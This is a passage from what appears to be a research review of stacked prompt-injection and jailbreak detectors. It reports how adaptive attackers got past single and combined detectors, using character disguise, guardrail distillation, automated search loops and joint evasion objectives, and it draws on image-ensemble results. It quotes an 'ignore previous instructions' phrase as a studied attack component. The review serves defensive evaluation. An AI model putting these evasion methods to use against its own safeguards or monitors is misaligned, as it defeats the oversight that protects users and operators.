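| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | 68% |
| Vijil | 0.9% | 88% | 15% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 3% |

Disguised characters got past four of the five detectors at least 70% of the time, without any optimisation. The word-level attacks had to be run separately on each detector, so the last column doesn't measure transfer, but an attack that rarely beats Prompt Guard when aimed at it is unlikely to beat it when aimed at another detector. Prompt Guard and version 2 of Protect AI's classifier are both based on DeBERTa encoders, yet they were weak against different attacks. Pairing them would have helped against most of these attacks, but not against the most effective disguise, which got past every detector every time.

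These figures favour the attacker because Hackett and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the detector labelled it benign, though they acknowledge that the changes may weaken the injection itself. The figures also favour Prompt Guard, because the study measured detection only on attacks and so can't show how much of the detector's resistance came from flagging benign text too.

Hackett and colleagues then tested whether an open detector can help an attacker against a closed one. A word-level attack begins by ranking words by their influence on the detector's verdict. That is difficult with Azure's Prompt Shield, which returns a label but no score, so they computed the rankings on version 2 of Protect AI's classifier and used them to choose which words to alter for Azure. Seven of the eight algorithms succeeded more often on injections, and the average success rate rose from 64%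 to 70%. Six succeeded more often on jailbreaks, but the average rose only from 13% to 14.6%, little more than one extra prompt out of 78. The rankings may have helped so little with jailbreaks because Protect AI's classifier isn't trained to detect them.

A gain of six points is modest, especially since Azure already missed 41% of the unaltered injections. Some knowledge of which words matter transferred, but the attacker still had to develop the attacks by querying Azure while altering the words.

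Attacks built for one detector can also fail almost completely on others. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes small changes to images that make safety filters flag harmless content, with the aim of disrupting a service. The changes worked 76% to 86% of the time on the filter they were built for and 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the others. The paper attributes the drop to the filters' different vision encoders, which fits the explanation based on internal representations. It tested image changes that cause false alarms, not text that evades detection, so it provides little evidence of how often a prompt injection that fools one detector would fool others.

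Results for language-model monitors, which watch what an AI agent does, fall in between. *Agent-as-a-Proxy* (Isbarov and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that, across eleven monitors, evading one correlated with evading another at about 0.41 on average. Ensembles of four monitors missed 3.5% of attacks when one monitor's flag was enough and 7.5% under a majority vote, but nobody had optimised the attacks against the ensembles.

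### Copying a closed guardrail

An attacker without a suitable open detector can try to build one. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the safeguards in ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, starting each time from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The copy answers a prompt, the commercial system scores the answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the copy to earn higher scores. The method bases new training prompts on those where the copy and the original differ most, which concentrates the queries on cases the copy hasn't yet learned. The queries cost less than $85.

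It is less clear how closely the copies match the original. Yao and colleagues report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, but it comes from a multiple-choice test of ethical values. The copies also separated malicious prompts from harmless ones fairly well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.86 and 0.97, but any decent detector would do that, whether or not it resembled ChatGPT's. When Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, scored responses to jailbreak prompts for toxicity, ChatGPT's averaged 0.025 and its copy's averaged 0.201, so the copy let through much that the original stopped.

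An attacker needs the copy to miss the same attacks as the original, and none of these tests measures that. The distillation experiment by Angell and colleagues comes closer, because it showed that jailbreaks found on an imitation work better on the model it imitates. It also weakens the case for Yao and colleagues' suggestion that operators watch for suspicious patterns of queries, because Angell and colleagues sent the imitated model only harmless instructions, which would be hard to distinguish from normal use. But they were attacking a chat model's built-in refusals, and imitating its harmless answers wouldn't reveal much about a separate filter that reacts only to attacks.

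### Why ordinary requests carry over best

A gibberish suffix works by pushing one model's activations in a particular direction. It often fails on another model, which may split the same string into different tokens and have different weights. A plausible request relies on the model working out what people want from text and acting on it, which every useful assistant has to do. Developers can't train this out of a model without making it less useful.

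Detectors are similarly limited by their false positive rates. Nasr and colleagues note that detectors can't flag triggers that look harmless out of context without causing many more false alarms. A message like Nate's resembles thousands of genuine emails, and any detector with a tolerable false positive rate has to let those through. Two detectors built by different companies on different data will therefore tend to miss the same message. Gibberish is easier to flag without false alarms. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, and got about 17,500 for the GCG suffixes and 128 for their optimised readable prompts, so a simple threshold would separate the two.

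Readable attacks don't always transfer, though. Li and colleagues also tried 33 hand-written injections collected from research papers and online communities. On their five main tasks, these succeeded 73% of the time on Qwen2.5 and never on GPT-4o-mini, possibly because OpenAI had trained its model against well-known attacks. On two other tasks, they succeeded 32% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, so the attacker's goal matters too.

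Using fixed prompts, Zhou and colleagues found that a telltale phrase can weaken an attack on one model but strengthen it on another. A sentence recommending acceptance on the paper's merits raised GPT-5's rating by 0.82, while a similar recommendation combined with a command to ignore previous instructions raised it by only 0.20. On DeepSeek, adding the command increased the gain from 0.92 to 2.80. An attacker who doesn't know which models are behind a gateway is thus safer leaving the command out, even though it would make the attack stronger against some of them.

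The assistant may ignore a request as mild as the one in Nate's email. But when it does act on such a request, adding another detector that reads only the message probably won't help much, because whether the email is an attack depends on what the user asked for and who Nate is, and a detector can't determine either from the wording.

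## What did research on image classifiers find about ensembles of defences?

Researchers were combining classifiers to resist adaptive attackers long before prompt injection became a concern. Most of this work concerns images, but the idea came from filters for spam and network intrusions. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) studied filters that add up a weight for each feature of an input, such as each word in an email. If a few words carry most of the weight, a spammer can get past the filter by changing only those. Training many filters on random samples of the data or features and averaging them tends to spread the weight over more words, so the spammer has to change more of the email. Other early ensembles did worse, and *CARE* (2024) describes attackers who easily evaded ensembles of decision trees by using only the ensemble's final decisions.

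Image research also measures a defence by how much the attacker has to change an image. A defence is useful if it forces the attacker to make changes that people would notice. The attacker starts with a picture that the classifier gets right and adjusts its pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, until the classifier gets it wrong. Some researchers measure the size of the adjustment, called the distortion, as the square root of the sum of squared changes. Others use the largest change to any single value, which they often limit to 8/255, about 3% of the range. The usual test sets are MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

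### Combining weak defences

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors that several groups had built to catch altered images, and got past all of them. One had caught 98.5% of the altered digits made by an attacker who didn't know about it. Once the attacker knew, every attack succeeded, and the average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Carlini and Wagner's main technique was to merge the classifier and the detector into one classifier with an extra class, "attack", which it outputs whenever the detector would flag the image. To succeed, an ordinary attack aimed at any other class then has to fool both the original classifier and the detector.

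The hardest of the ten defences to beat ran the network 30 times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. It caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then searched for changes that fooled many of the randomly reduced networks at once, and 98% of these attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10, this took about five times the usual distortion, but people still couldn't see the changes. Another of the ten combined several stages and flagged an image if any stage did. Its first stage caught only 62% of altered digits while flagging 37% of normal ones, and all the stages together flagged 92% of normal ones.

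He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether combining weak defences produces a strong one. They tested three combinations, each against an attacker with full knowledge of it.

Feature squeezing simplifies an image by reducing the number of colour levels and, separately, by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The classifier labels the original and both simplified versions, and the defence flags the image if the three answers differ too much. In its designers' tests with static attacks, the detector was right on 99.74% of images. Warren He and colleagues searched for changes that fooled the classifier on both the original and the median-filtered version. Reducing the colour levels destroys the gradient, so they left that version out of the search and checked whether each candidate image passed the full detector.

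The "specialists+1" defence combines one general classifier with 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the ten digits. It gives a high-confidence answer only when the general classifier and every specialist trained on the chosen digit agree. He et al. added up the errors of all the relevant classifiers and searched for a change to the image that made them all choose the same wrong digit. They kept only images that the ensemble labelled with higher confidence than was typical for normal images.

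Last, He and colleagues combined three detectors that separate groups had proposed, flagging an image if any of the three did. One detector examines the image, another examines the classifier's inner layers, and the third measures how unusual the final layer's activations are. To attack this ensemble, they reused the extra-class technique, replacing the single detector's score with the highest of the three detectors' scores.

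They got past all three combinations. These are the average distortions their attacks needed:

| Defence | Images | No defence | Strongest member alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 3.65 | not measured | 3.87 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

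Each distortion in the table is an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because the attack may have missed the smallest change that works. That probably happened with the attack on colour reduction alone, which is why the combination looks weaker than colour reduction in the second row. An image that passes the combined detector gets similar answers in all three versions, so it would usually beat colour reduction alone as well.

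The three detectors raised the required distortion by about 60%, but the changes remained invisible. He et al. suspected that transfer made the attack easier. Images built to fool the detector that examines the image also fooled the inner-layer detector 43% of the time, and the reverse happened 51% of the time. Both kinds fooled the final-layer detector more than 90% of the time. That detector probably added little, since Carlini and Wagner had found that it didn't work on CIFAR-10 even against attackers unaware of it. Transfer between the other two was far from complete, yet a joint attack still got past all three, so low transfer between detectors doesn't by itself protect an ensemble.

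### Would more diversity help?

Meng, Su and colleagues, in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*, replied that He and colleagues had combined too few defences, "less than 3". Specialists+1 actually had 21 classifiers, but they were less varied than Meng and colleagues had in mind. In their own framework, which they revised as *ATHENA* (2020), each member transforms the image in its own way, such as by rotating, shifting, compressing or denoising it, and then applies a classifier trained on images transformed in that way. They built 72 members for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, and combined their outputs by voting or averaging.

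In the first version of the paper, accuracy rises steadily as members are added, but the ensemble counts as correct whenever at least one member is correct. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a demonstration, because nobody can tell which member is right without already knowing the answer. But a stack of detectors can apply almost the same rule by flagging an input whenever any detector flags it.

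ATHENA's results depend heavily on what the attacker knew. In most tests, the attacker built altered images against an undefended network without knowing that ATHENA existed. Another attacker trained a copy of the ensemble on its outputs for up to 5,000 queries. Attacks built on these copies transferred about 26% less often to ATHENA than to an undefended network. Both attackers are weaker than the one He and colleagues assumed.

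Meng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew everything about the 22-member ensemble. The attacker repeatedly picked a member that the image hadn't yet fooled and added a small change computed against that member, stopping when enough members were wrong or the image had changed too much. With a tight limit on distortion, 7.4% of the images fooled a majority vote. With the loosest limit, 71.8% did, and each fooled 18 of the 22 members on average. A better attack would probably have needed less distortion, because this one computed each change with a fast one-step method and targeted one member at a time instead of looking for a change that worked on all of them. Carlini and Wagner had warned against relying on the one-step method because many defences that stop it fail against stronger attacks. In the first version of the paper, the 72-member ensemble's accuracy on MNIST fell to 6%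 against a fully informed attacker.

Meng and colleagues argue that such attacks take a lot of computation and are easy to notice. The strongest took 34 seconds per image, which is hardly prohibitive. It distorted the images heavily, and an added detector caught 89.8% of the altered digits, but the attacker hadn't tried to evade that detector. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack on a modified defence has to take the change into account, so testing the added detector requires a new attack. The detector also used code from the group that made two of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner had already beaten. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) later tested adaptive attacks on ensembles of transformations and concluded that these ensembles don't provide the robustness expected of them.

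### Training members to differ

A designer can also train an ensemble's members to differ, instead of collecting varied ones. ADP, by Pang and colleagues (2019), trains the members together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong answers. Given a picture of a cat, every member should answer "cat", but one might rank "dog" second and another "frog". This is meant to make it harder for an attacker to push them all toward the same mistake.

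Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested ADP along with twelve other published defences, most of which had already faced attacks that their designers considered adaptive. They got past all thirteen. With each pixel value allowed to change by at most 0.01, ADP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as they improved the attack:

| Attack | Accuracy |
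|---|---|
| As originally reported, with 10 steps | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The original test had stopped too early, and none of these improvements exploited anything particular to ADP. One warning sign was that, under a looser limit, ADP had appeared to beat a leading model trained directly on attacks, by 30.4% to 27.8%.

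Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, argued that ADP had diversified the wrong thing, because members that disagree about second choices can still share weaknesses. DVERGE makes small changes to an image until one member internally represents it as a different image, then trains the other members to give the changed image its original label. Yang and colleagues report that this almost eliminated the transfer of attacks between members. But they designed DVERGE against attackers who don't have the weights and must rely on transfer, and they add training on attacks to resist those who do. Without that training, each member is still easy to fool, and an attacker with the weights can search for a single change that exploits a different weakness in each.

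*TRS* (2021) explains mathematically why giving members perpendicular gradients limits transfer only if the models are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly from one image to the next. When two models' gradients are perpendicular at an image, a tiny change that hurts one doesn't affect the other. Without smoothness, both can still make the same mistake when the change is slightly larger. TRS trains for both properties, and it did better than six earlier kinds of ensemble against eight attacks that used the models' weights.

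### How masked gradients make an ensemble look strong

An attacker who has the model's weights usually follows the gradient, changing the input in small steps in the direction that most increases the error. A defence masks its gradients when they no longer point toward nearby inputs that the model misclassifies, even though those inputs still exist. For example, a function that rounds 0.83 to 1 also rounds 0.84 to 1, so its gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. The attack then fails, and the designer may conclude that the defence is robust.

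Ensembles are especially prone to masking because designers often combine members with votes, maxima or medians, which can hide useful gradients, and sometimes add randomness. In one ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues tested, each classifier learned a different random split of the classes into two groups, and the pattern of answers identified the class. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy even when the attacker could change every pixel value by 0.5. This is implausible because such an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then beat chance. The code chained together several numerically unstable operations, which Tramèr and colleagues removed from the version they attacked. They also aimed the attack at several wrong classes and ran it from several starting points. With changes limited to 0.031 per pixel value, the ensemble's accuracy fell from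 a reported 57% to under 5%.

Gradient masking was still misleading researchers in 2024. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble inside a single network. The network receives each image at four resolutions with random noise and shifts, and separate classifiers make predictions from several of its layers. They had noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the middle layers still mostly represent a dog. To stop one overconfident layer from swaying the result, they replaced averaging with a rule called CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across layers, and finally takes the median or third-highest score for each class. They reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with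 changes to each pixel value limited to 8/255 of its range. Attacks also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the wrong class, which researchers had previously seen in models that really were robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code and improved the attack in stages. They report these accuracies on 100 test images:

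| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different objective | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from computing the attack on a copy without CrossMax and then using the resulting images on the real defence. CrossMax had made images that fool the classifier harder to find, but the classifier still got them wrong. Fort found a bug in Zhang and colleagues' first attempt that allowed changes ten times too large, and the table shows the corrected results. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also reported 78% and 51% for versions with some training on attacks, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't test those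 models because they hadn't been released.

### What held up

Zhang and colleagues write that attackers have eventually broken every defence without a mathematical guarantee except adversarial training. At each step of adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model and trains it to label the resulting images correctly. The attack used in training has to be strong. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that models trained on one-step attacks learn to weaken those attacks instead of resisting strong ones, which is another form of gradient masking.

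Against attacks limited to 8/255, the best models on CIFAR-10 reached about 73% accuracy in mid-2024, judging by the margin that Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed over them. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports that combining 17 attacks lowered the accuracy of the top-ranked models by less than one percentage point compared with AutoAttack, so these figures have proved reliable. But the models still fail on about one image in four, and that rate covers only changes within the limit they trained on. Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary images.

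A developer can train an entire ensemble this way. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) trained ensembles of three networks on attacks designed to fool every member as well as the ensemble. Fewer attacks then fooled all the members at once than after ordinary adversarial training. But Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial training alone.

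The other lasting approach provides a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, often 1,000, classifies each copy, and takes the most common label. This is an ensemble in which every member is the same network looking at a different noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that if the winning label has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, no change smaller than the following distance can alter the result:

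guaranteed distance = σΦ⁻¹(p)

This matches the formula that Ford and colleagues used for the distance to the nearest error, but here it is a guarantee for the vote and doesn't assume a flat boundary. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the guaranteed distance is 0.32, more than the average of 0.18 that He and colleagues needed to beat three detectors. At p = 99.9% it is only 0.77. The defender has to estimate p from a sample, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

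The vote requires running the network many times per image, and the noise makes mistakes more common. When Meng and colleagues tried smoothing on CIFAR-100, the smoothed network mislabelled between 57% and 65% of altered images regardless of the attack, and it did worse than the undefended network on unaltered images. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which gets past certified defences by making changes that are too large for the guarantee to cover but still look natural, such as smooth shifts in shading.

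### How text differs

An image attacker can change a pixel value by a tiny amount and see how the classifier's score responds. Text changes in whole words, so a gradient only roughly indicates which replacement will help. This makes the search harder, so a stack of text detectors may be harder to break than the image ensembles were. The certified defence is also harder to apply to text, because a defender can't add a little random noise to a word and would have to delete or replace words instead.

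The text attacker is also freer to change his input. Nearly all of the image experiments required the altered picture to stay close to the original, and the better ensembles made the attacker change it more. Nate has no original email to stay close to, so he can write anything the assistant will act on. A stack of detectors that forces him to rewrite his whole message may therefore delay him by only a few minutes. A guarantee covering small changes to one email also wouldn't stop him from writing a different one.

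## How do attackers work against one detector, and against several at once?

Nate can rewrite his email as often as he likes, but that only helps if he can tell which versions come closer to working. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, six of which detect prompt injections, using four versions of their loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating.

### Four versions of the loop

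An attacker with a model's weights can use gradient-based methods such as GCG, which produced the universal suffixes of 2023. GCG uses gradients to estimate how each possible token swap in a suffix would change the loss, then tries the most promising swaps and keeps the best. With standard settings, it runs 500 steps of 512 candidates each to produce a 20-token suffix, or 256,000 evaluations. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. They used GCG on only one of the 12 defences, a jailbreak defence.

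In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model writes the attacks. It submits a text, receives the target's response and a score, and tries again, up to five times per session. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions for each example and adjusted the model's weights so that it would write texts like the high-scoring ones more often.

The search version keeps a pool of past attempts instead of changing the weights. Gemini-2.5 Pro reads a sample of these attempts with their scores and writes new ones, eight at a time. Another model rates how close each attempt came to succeeding, from 1 to 10. The program sorts the pool by length and diversity so that one promising style doesn't crowd out the others. It stops after 800 queries.

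To test human attackers, Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text. Shorter successful injections earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep refining an attack after it worked.

### Results against single detectors

Nasr and colleagues tested most of the injection detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated tools such as email and a calendar. They used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and the search attack could see each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's goal, so the text had to get past the detector and also work on the model. These are the results with Gemini-2.5 Pro as the agent:

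| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

When an attack succeeded, getting past the detector usually took only a few dozen extra queries. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but with it the agent completed only about half as many of the users' tasks as without a defence. Protect AI's classifier reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that even the modest resistance they saw would remain if operators tuned the detectors to a tolerable false positive rate.

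The agent's own model mattered as much as the detector. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 75% with Prompt Guard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect running several searches in parallel to raise these figures.

DataSentinel, which checks whether a separate model still repeats a secret key, needed a different test. The user asked for one harmless classification task, such as judging sentiment, and the attacker tried to make the model do another, such as spotting spam. The reinforcement-learning attack got past the detector every time, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without the defence. The successful texts redefined the user's task instead of telling the model to drop it. The attacker failed almost completely early in training, then had a few partial successes and improved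 very quickly. A tester with a smaller budget might therefore have concluded that DataSentinel was secure.

MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about its hidden second run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. The informed attacker found injections that took effect only while the model was working on the user's real request, so nothing suspicious appeared in the second run.

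Nasr and colleagues also write that their attacks kept working "even when multiple guardrails are combined". They give no figures for this in the main text or appendices, and they describe testing each defence in isolation. The closest results they report pair a detector with Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore injected instructions. The search succeeded 96% of the time against this model alone, 95% when Prompt Guard was added, 94% with Protect AI's classifier, 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard. The median number of queries rose from 37 to between 54 and 93. These results show that two different safeguards can fail together, but not how two detectors would do.

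### People and automated search

The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to 500 people worked on a scenario and the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

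A person may therefore still beat a detector that withstands an automated search. But success rates per submission are a poor measure of how well a detector resists people, because they combine attempts by experts, beginners and people who submit almost at random. With Gemini-2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% succeeded against Prompt Guard. The detector is unlikely to have made the attack easier, so the difference probably reflects who was submitting and how much they had practised.

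### Writing several detectors into one objective

To attack a second detector, an attacker can keep the same loop and change only how it scores candidates. Let ℓ(x) measure how far the injection x is from working, for example as the negative log-probability that the model takes the action the attacker wants. As before, sᵢ is the score of member i and tᵢ is its threshold. Against flag-if-any, the attacker's problem is:

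minimise ℓ(x), subject to sᵢ(x) ≤ tᵢ for every i

Most search methods need a single number to improve, so the attacker turns the constraints into penalties. One option is a weighted sum:

J(x) = ℓ(x) + λ₁s₁(x) + … + λₙsₙ(x)

Another is to penalise only the largest excess over a threshold:

J(x) = ℓ(x) + λ · max(0, s₁(x) − t₁, …, sₙ(x) − tₙ)

An attacker facing several detectors can minimise the weighted sum of their scores or the largest amount by which any score exceeds its threshold. These objectives can rank candidates differently. Suppose two detectors have thresholds of 0.5. One injection scores 0.1 on the first and 0.7 on the second, and another scores 0.45 on both. With equal weights, the sum favours the first injection (0.8 against 0.9), although the second detector blocks it. The largest excess favours the second injection (zero against 0.2), which passes both detectors. However,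 this objective ignores progress against every detector except the one furthest over its threshold. He et al. used the highest of three scores in their joint attack on image detectors.

The attacker can adapt the objective to other rules for combining detectors. If the ensemble takes a majority vote of three, the attacker can penalise the second-largest excess. If it averages the scores, the attacker can penalise the excess of the average.

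Researchers have mostly used such objectives against one model and one detector. To attack DataSentinel, Nasr and colleagues minimized the perplexity of the attacker's target output plus 1.5 times the perplexity of the secret key under the detection model. Lowering the first term makes the injection work, and lowering the second keeps the detector from flagging it. *BASIS* (2026) describes attacks on a probe, including a gradient attack that writes suffixes and a genetic search that evolves readable injections. Both add the probe's score to the loss on the attacker's target text.

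If the weight λ is too small, the search finds powerful injections that the detectors block, and if it is too large, the best solution is a harmless message.

### Where a joint search can get stuck

Changing a text to lower one detector's score can raise another's. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the scores of detectors A and B and can adjust two features of the text, u and v. Raising u by one unit raises A's score by 1 and lowers B's by 2. Raising v by one unit raises B's score by 1 and doesn't affect A's. An attacker who uses gradient descent on the sum of the scores will raise u and lower v by equal amounts, which lowers the sum but adds 1 to A's score for every 3 it takes off B's. Lowering u by one unit and v by three would instead lower both scores by 1.

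For two detectors, some small change will lower both scores unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. Exactly opposite gradients are unlikely when the attacker can adjust many features. Attacking text is harder than this suggests, because the attacker has to swap whole tokens and there may be no swap that lowers both scores. The change must also lower the score of each additional detector and keep the injection working.

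The search also gets harder when the attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded. Nasr and colleagues point out that this leaves the attacker with little better than random search, so they had a critic rate the target's responses. When detectors are stacked, the attacker may also be unable to tell from a single refusal whether a candidate got past two of three detectors or none.

Attackers can recover some of this information by averaging. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who didn't know which defence was in use and could only count how many of several user requests an injection hijacked. The attacker could use these counts to tell which injections worked better. A language model had six rounds to improve the injection. In each round, it read the earlier attempts and their counts, guessed what kind of defence was active, and wrote a new injection.

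With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% for AgentDojo's fixed attack to 28%, and against Protect AI's classifier from 7.2% to 15.4%. With Gemini-2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard reached only 4.6%. These rates are much lower than those in Nasr and colleagues' tests, where the attacker saw confidence scores and had up to 800 queries. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so the gap doesn't show precisely how much feedback helps an attacker. With the same number of queries to the target, the best of four earlier automated attacks reached 18.1% against PIGuard.

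Evading detection can also make an attack less effective, because forceful instructions tend to look like attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that prompts optimised only to make a model comply had high perplexity and unusual activations, and detectors caught them easily. When the optimisation also included a penalty designed for each detector, detection rates fell close to zero, so in those tests attacks could be both effective and hard to detect. *PIShield* (2025) reports the opposite for its own detector, a linear probe. Its miss rate stayed low under an attack optimised for both stealth and effect, and optimising injections to be effective made them easier to detect. However, PIShield's designers ran that test themselves, and most of the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their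 designers' adaptive tests.

How persuasive an injection must be depends on what the user asked for. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left to outside content. Their attack on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, and 54.2% when the user left the action itself open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. An injection in a to-do list can look like any other entry, so the attacker doesn't have to choose between evading the detector and persuading the model. A second detector that looks for instruction-like text would also have trouble telling the injection from a real entry.

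### A joint attack on two classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compares attackers who target one classifier with attackers who target two. The classifiers flag harmful prompts, so the results concern jailbreak filters. The attackers only had to lower the classifiers' scores, not make a chat model comply.

Leong began with an attacker who ignores the second classifier. He used GCG to add suffixes to 100 harmful prompts, and 49 of them scored below the 0.5 threshold of a DeBERTa-based classifier. He then ran those 49 through Llama Guard 3 and flagged any prompt on which the two classifiers' scores differed by more than they did on 95% of clean inputs. This caught 37 of the 49. When he replaced the optimised suffixes with random tokens, it flagged only 6, so it wasn't just reacting to gibberish.

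The Text-Moderation classifier caught 46, although it has the same architecture as the one under attack. Text-Moderation and Llama Guard together caught 48. Leong didn't adjust the thresholds to keep the pair's false positive rate constant, so some of the improvement may come from more frequent alarms. Still, a second classifier clearly helps against an attacker who doesn't target it, and in these tests it helped even when it had the same architecture as the first.

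For the joint attack, Leong used two versions of a larger DeBERTa classifier, saved at different points in its training. The attacker had the weights of both and minimised the average of their losses over 50 steps. After the attack, 11 of the 20 prompts got past both classifiers. But 7 of the 20 had got past the target classifier beforehand, and 5 of those were among the 11. Of the 13 prompts that both classifiers flagged at first, the attack got 6 past both.

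With so few prompts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 71%. It could also be higher with a better attack, because Leong's program computed the joint gradient incorrectly when the two copies represented tokens differently. Running the attack for 200 steps instead of 50 on the first ten prompts didn't make it succeed on any more of them.

Leong also tried an attacker who wants to avoid the alarm for disagreement. This attacker minimises the target's score f_A plus a penalty for any gap between it and the second classifier's score f_B:

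J = f_A + λ(f_B − f_A)²

Suppose the second classifier gives the prompt a harmfulness score of 1 whatever the attacker does. As the target's score falls, the first term improves but the penalty grows. The two effects balance when the gap between the scores reaches 1/(2λ). With λ = 2, the gap is 0.25 and the target's score gets stuck at 0.75, which is still high enough for the target to block the prompt. Leong calls this the stall condition.

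The target still blocked 14 of 20 prompts after this attack, and its final score for 9 of them was between 0.745 and 0.758. On another pair of copies, the target blocked only 3 of 10, although the attack stalled near the predicted gap on all three. The formula therefore predicts where an attack will stall but not how often attacks stall.

The stall also depends on the attacker's choice of objective, so defenders shouldn't count on it. The penalty rewards agreement between the classifiers even when both flag the prompt, which doesn't help the attacker. With λ = 0.5, the balance point moves to a target score of zero, and in a further test on 20 prompts, 25% were blocked, compared with 60% at λ = 8. An attacker who instead penalised the largest excess over a threshold would have no reason to stop at 0.75.

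Nobody has run the most important test for mixed stacks, which is to optimise one attack against different detectors at once. Leong took 50 suffixes that had fooled the DeBERTa classifier and tried them on Llama Guard 3. None fooled it, but he didn't optimise a suffix against both models. He suggests that a joint attack would be harder because the two models split text differently. 20 DeBERTa tokens become about 35 Llama Guard tokens, so swapping one DeBERTa token may change several Llama Guard tokens. This is plausible but untested, and a joint attack on image detectors by He and colleagues succeeded even though many of their single-detector attacks had failed to transfer.

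Jailbreak filters seem to be harder to evade than injection detectors because the attacker can't remove the harmful request. In another of Leong's tests, a language model rewrote 30 harmful prompts for up to 20 rounds, using the DeBERTa classifier's score as feedback, and got only one past the classifier. Nasr and colleagues' search also had a language model rewrite text in response to scores, but it succeeded far more often against injection detectors.

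### Attacking one stage at a time

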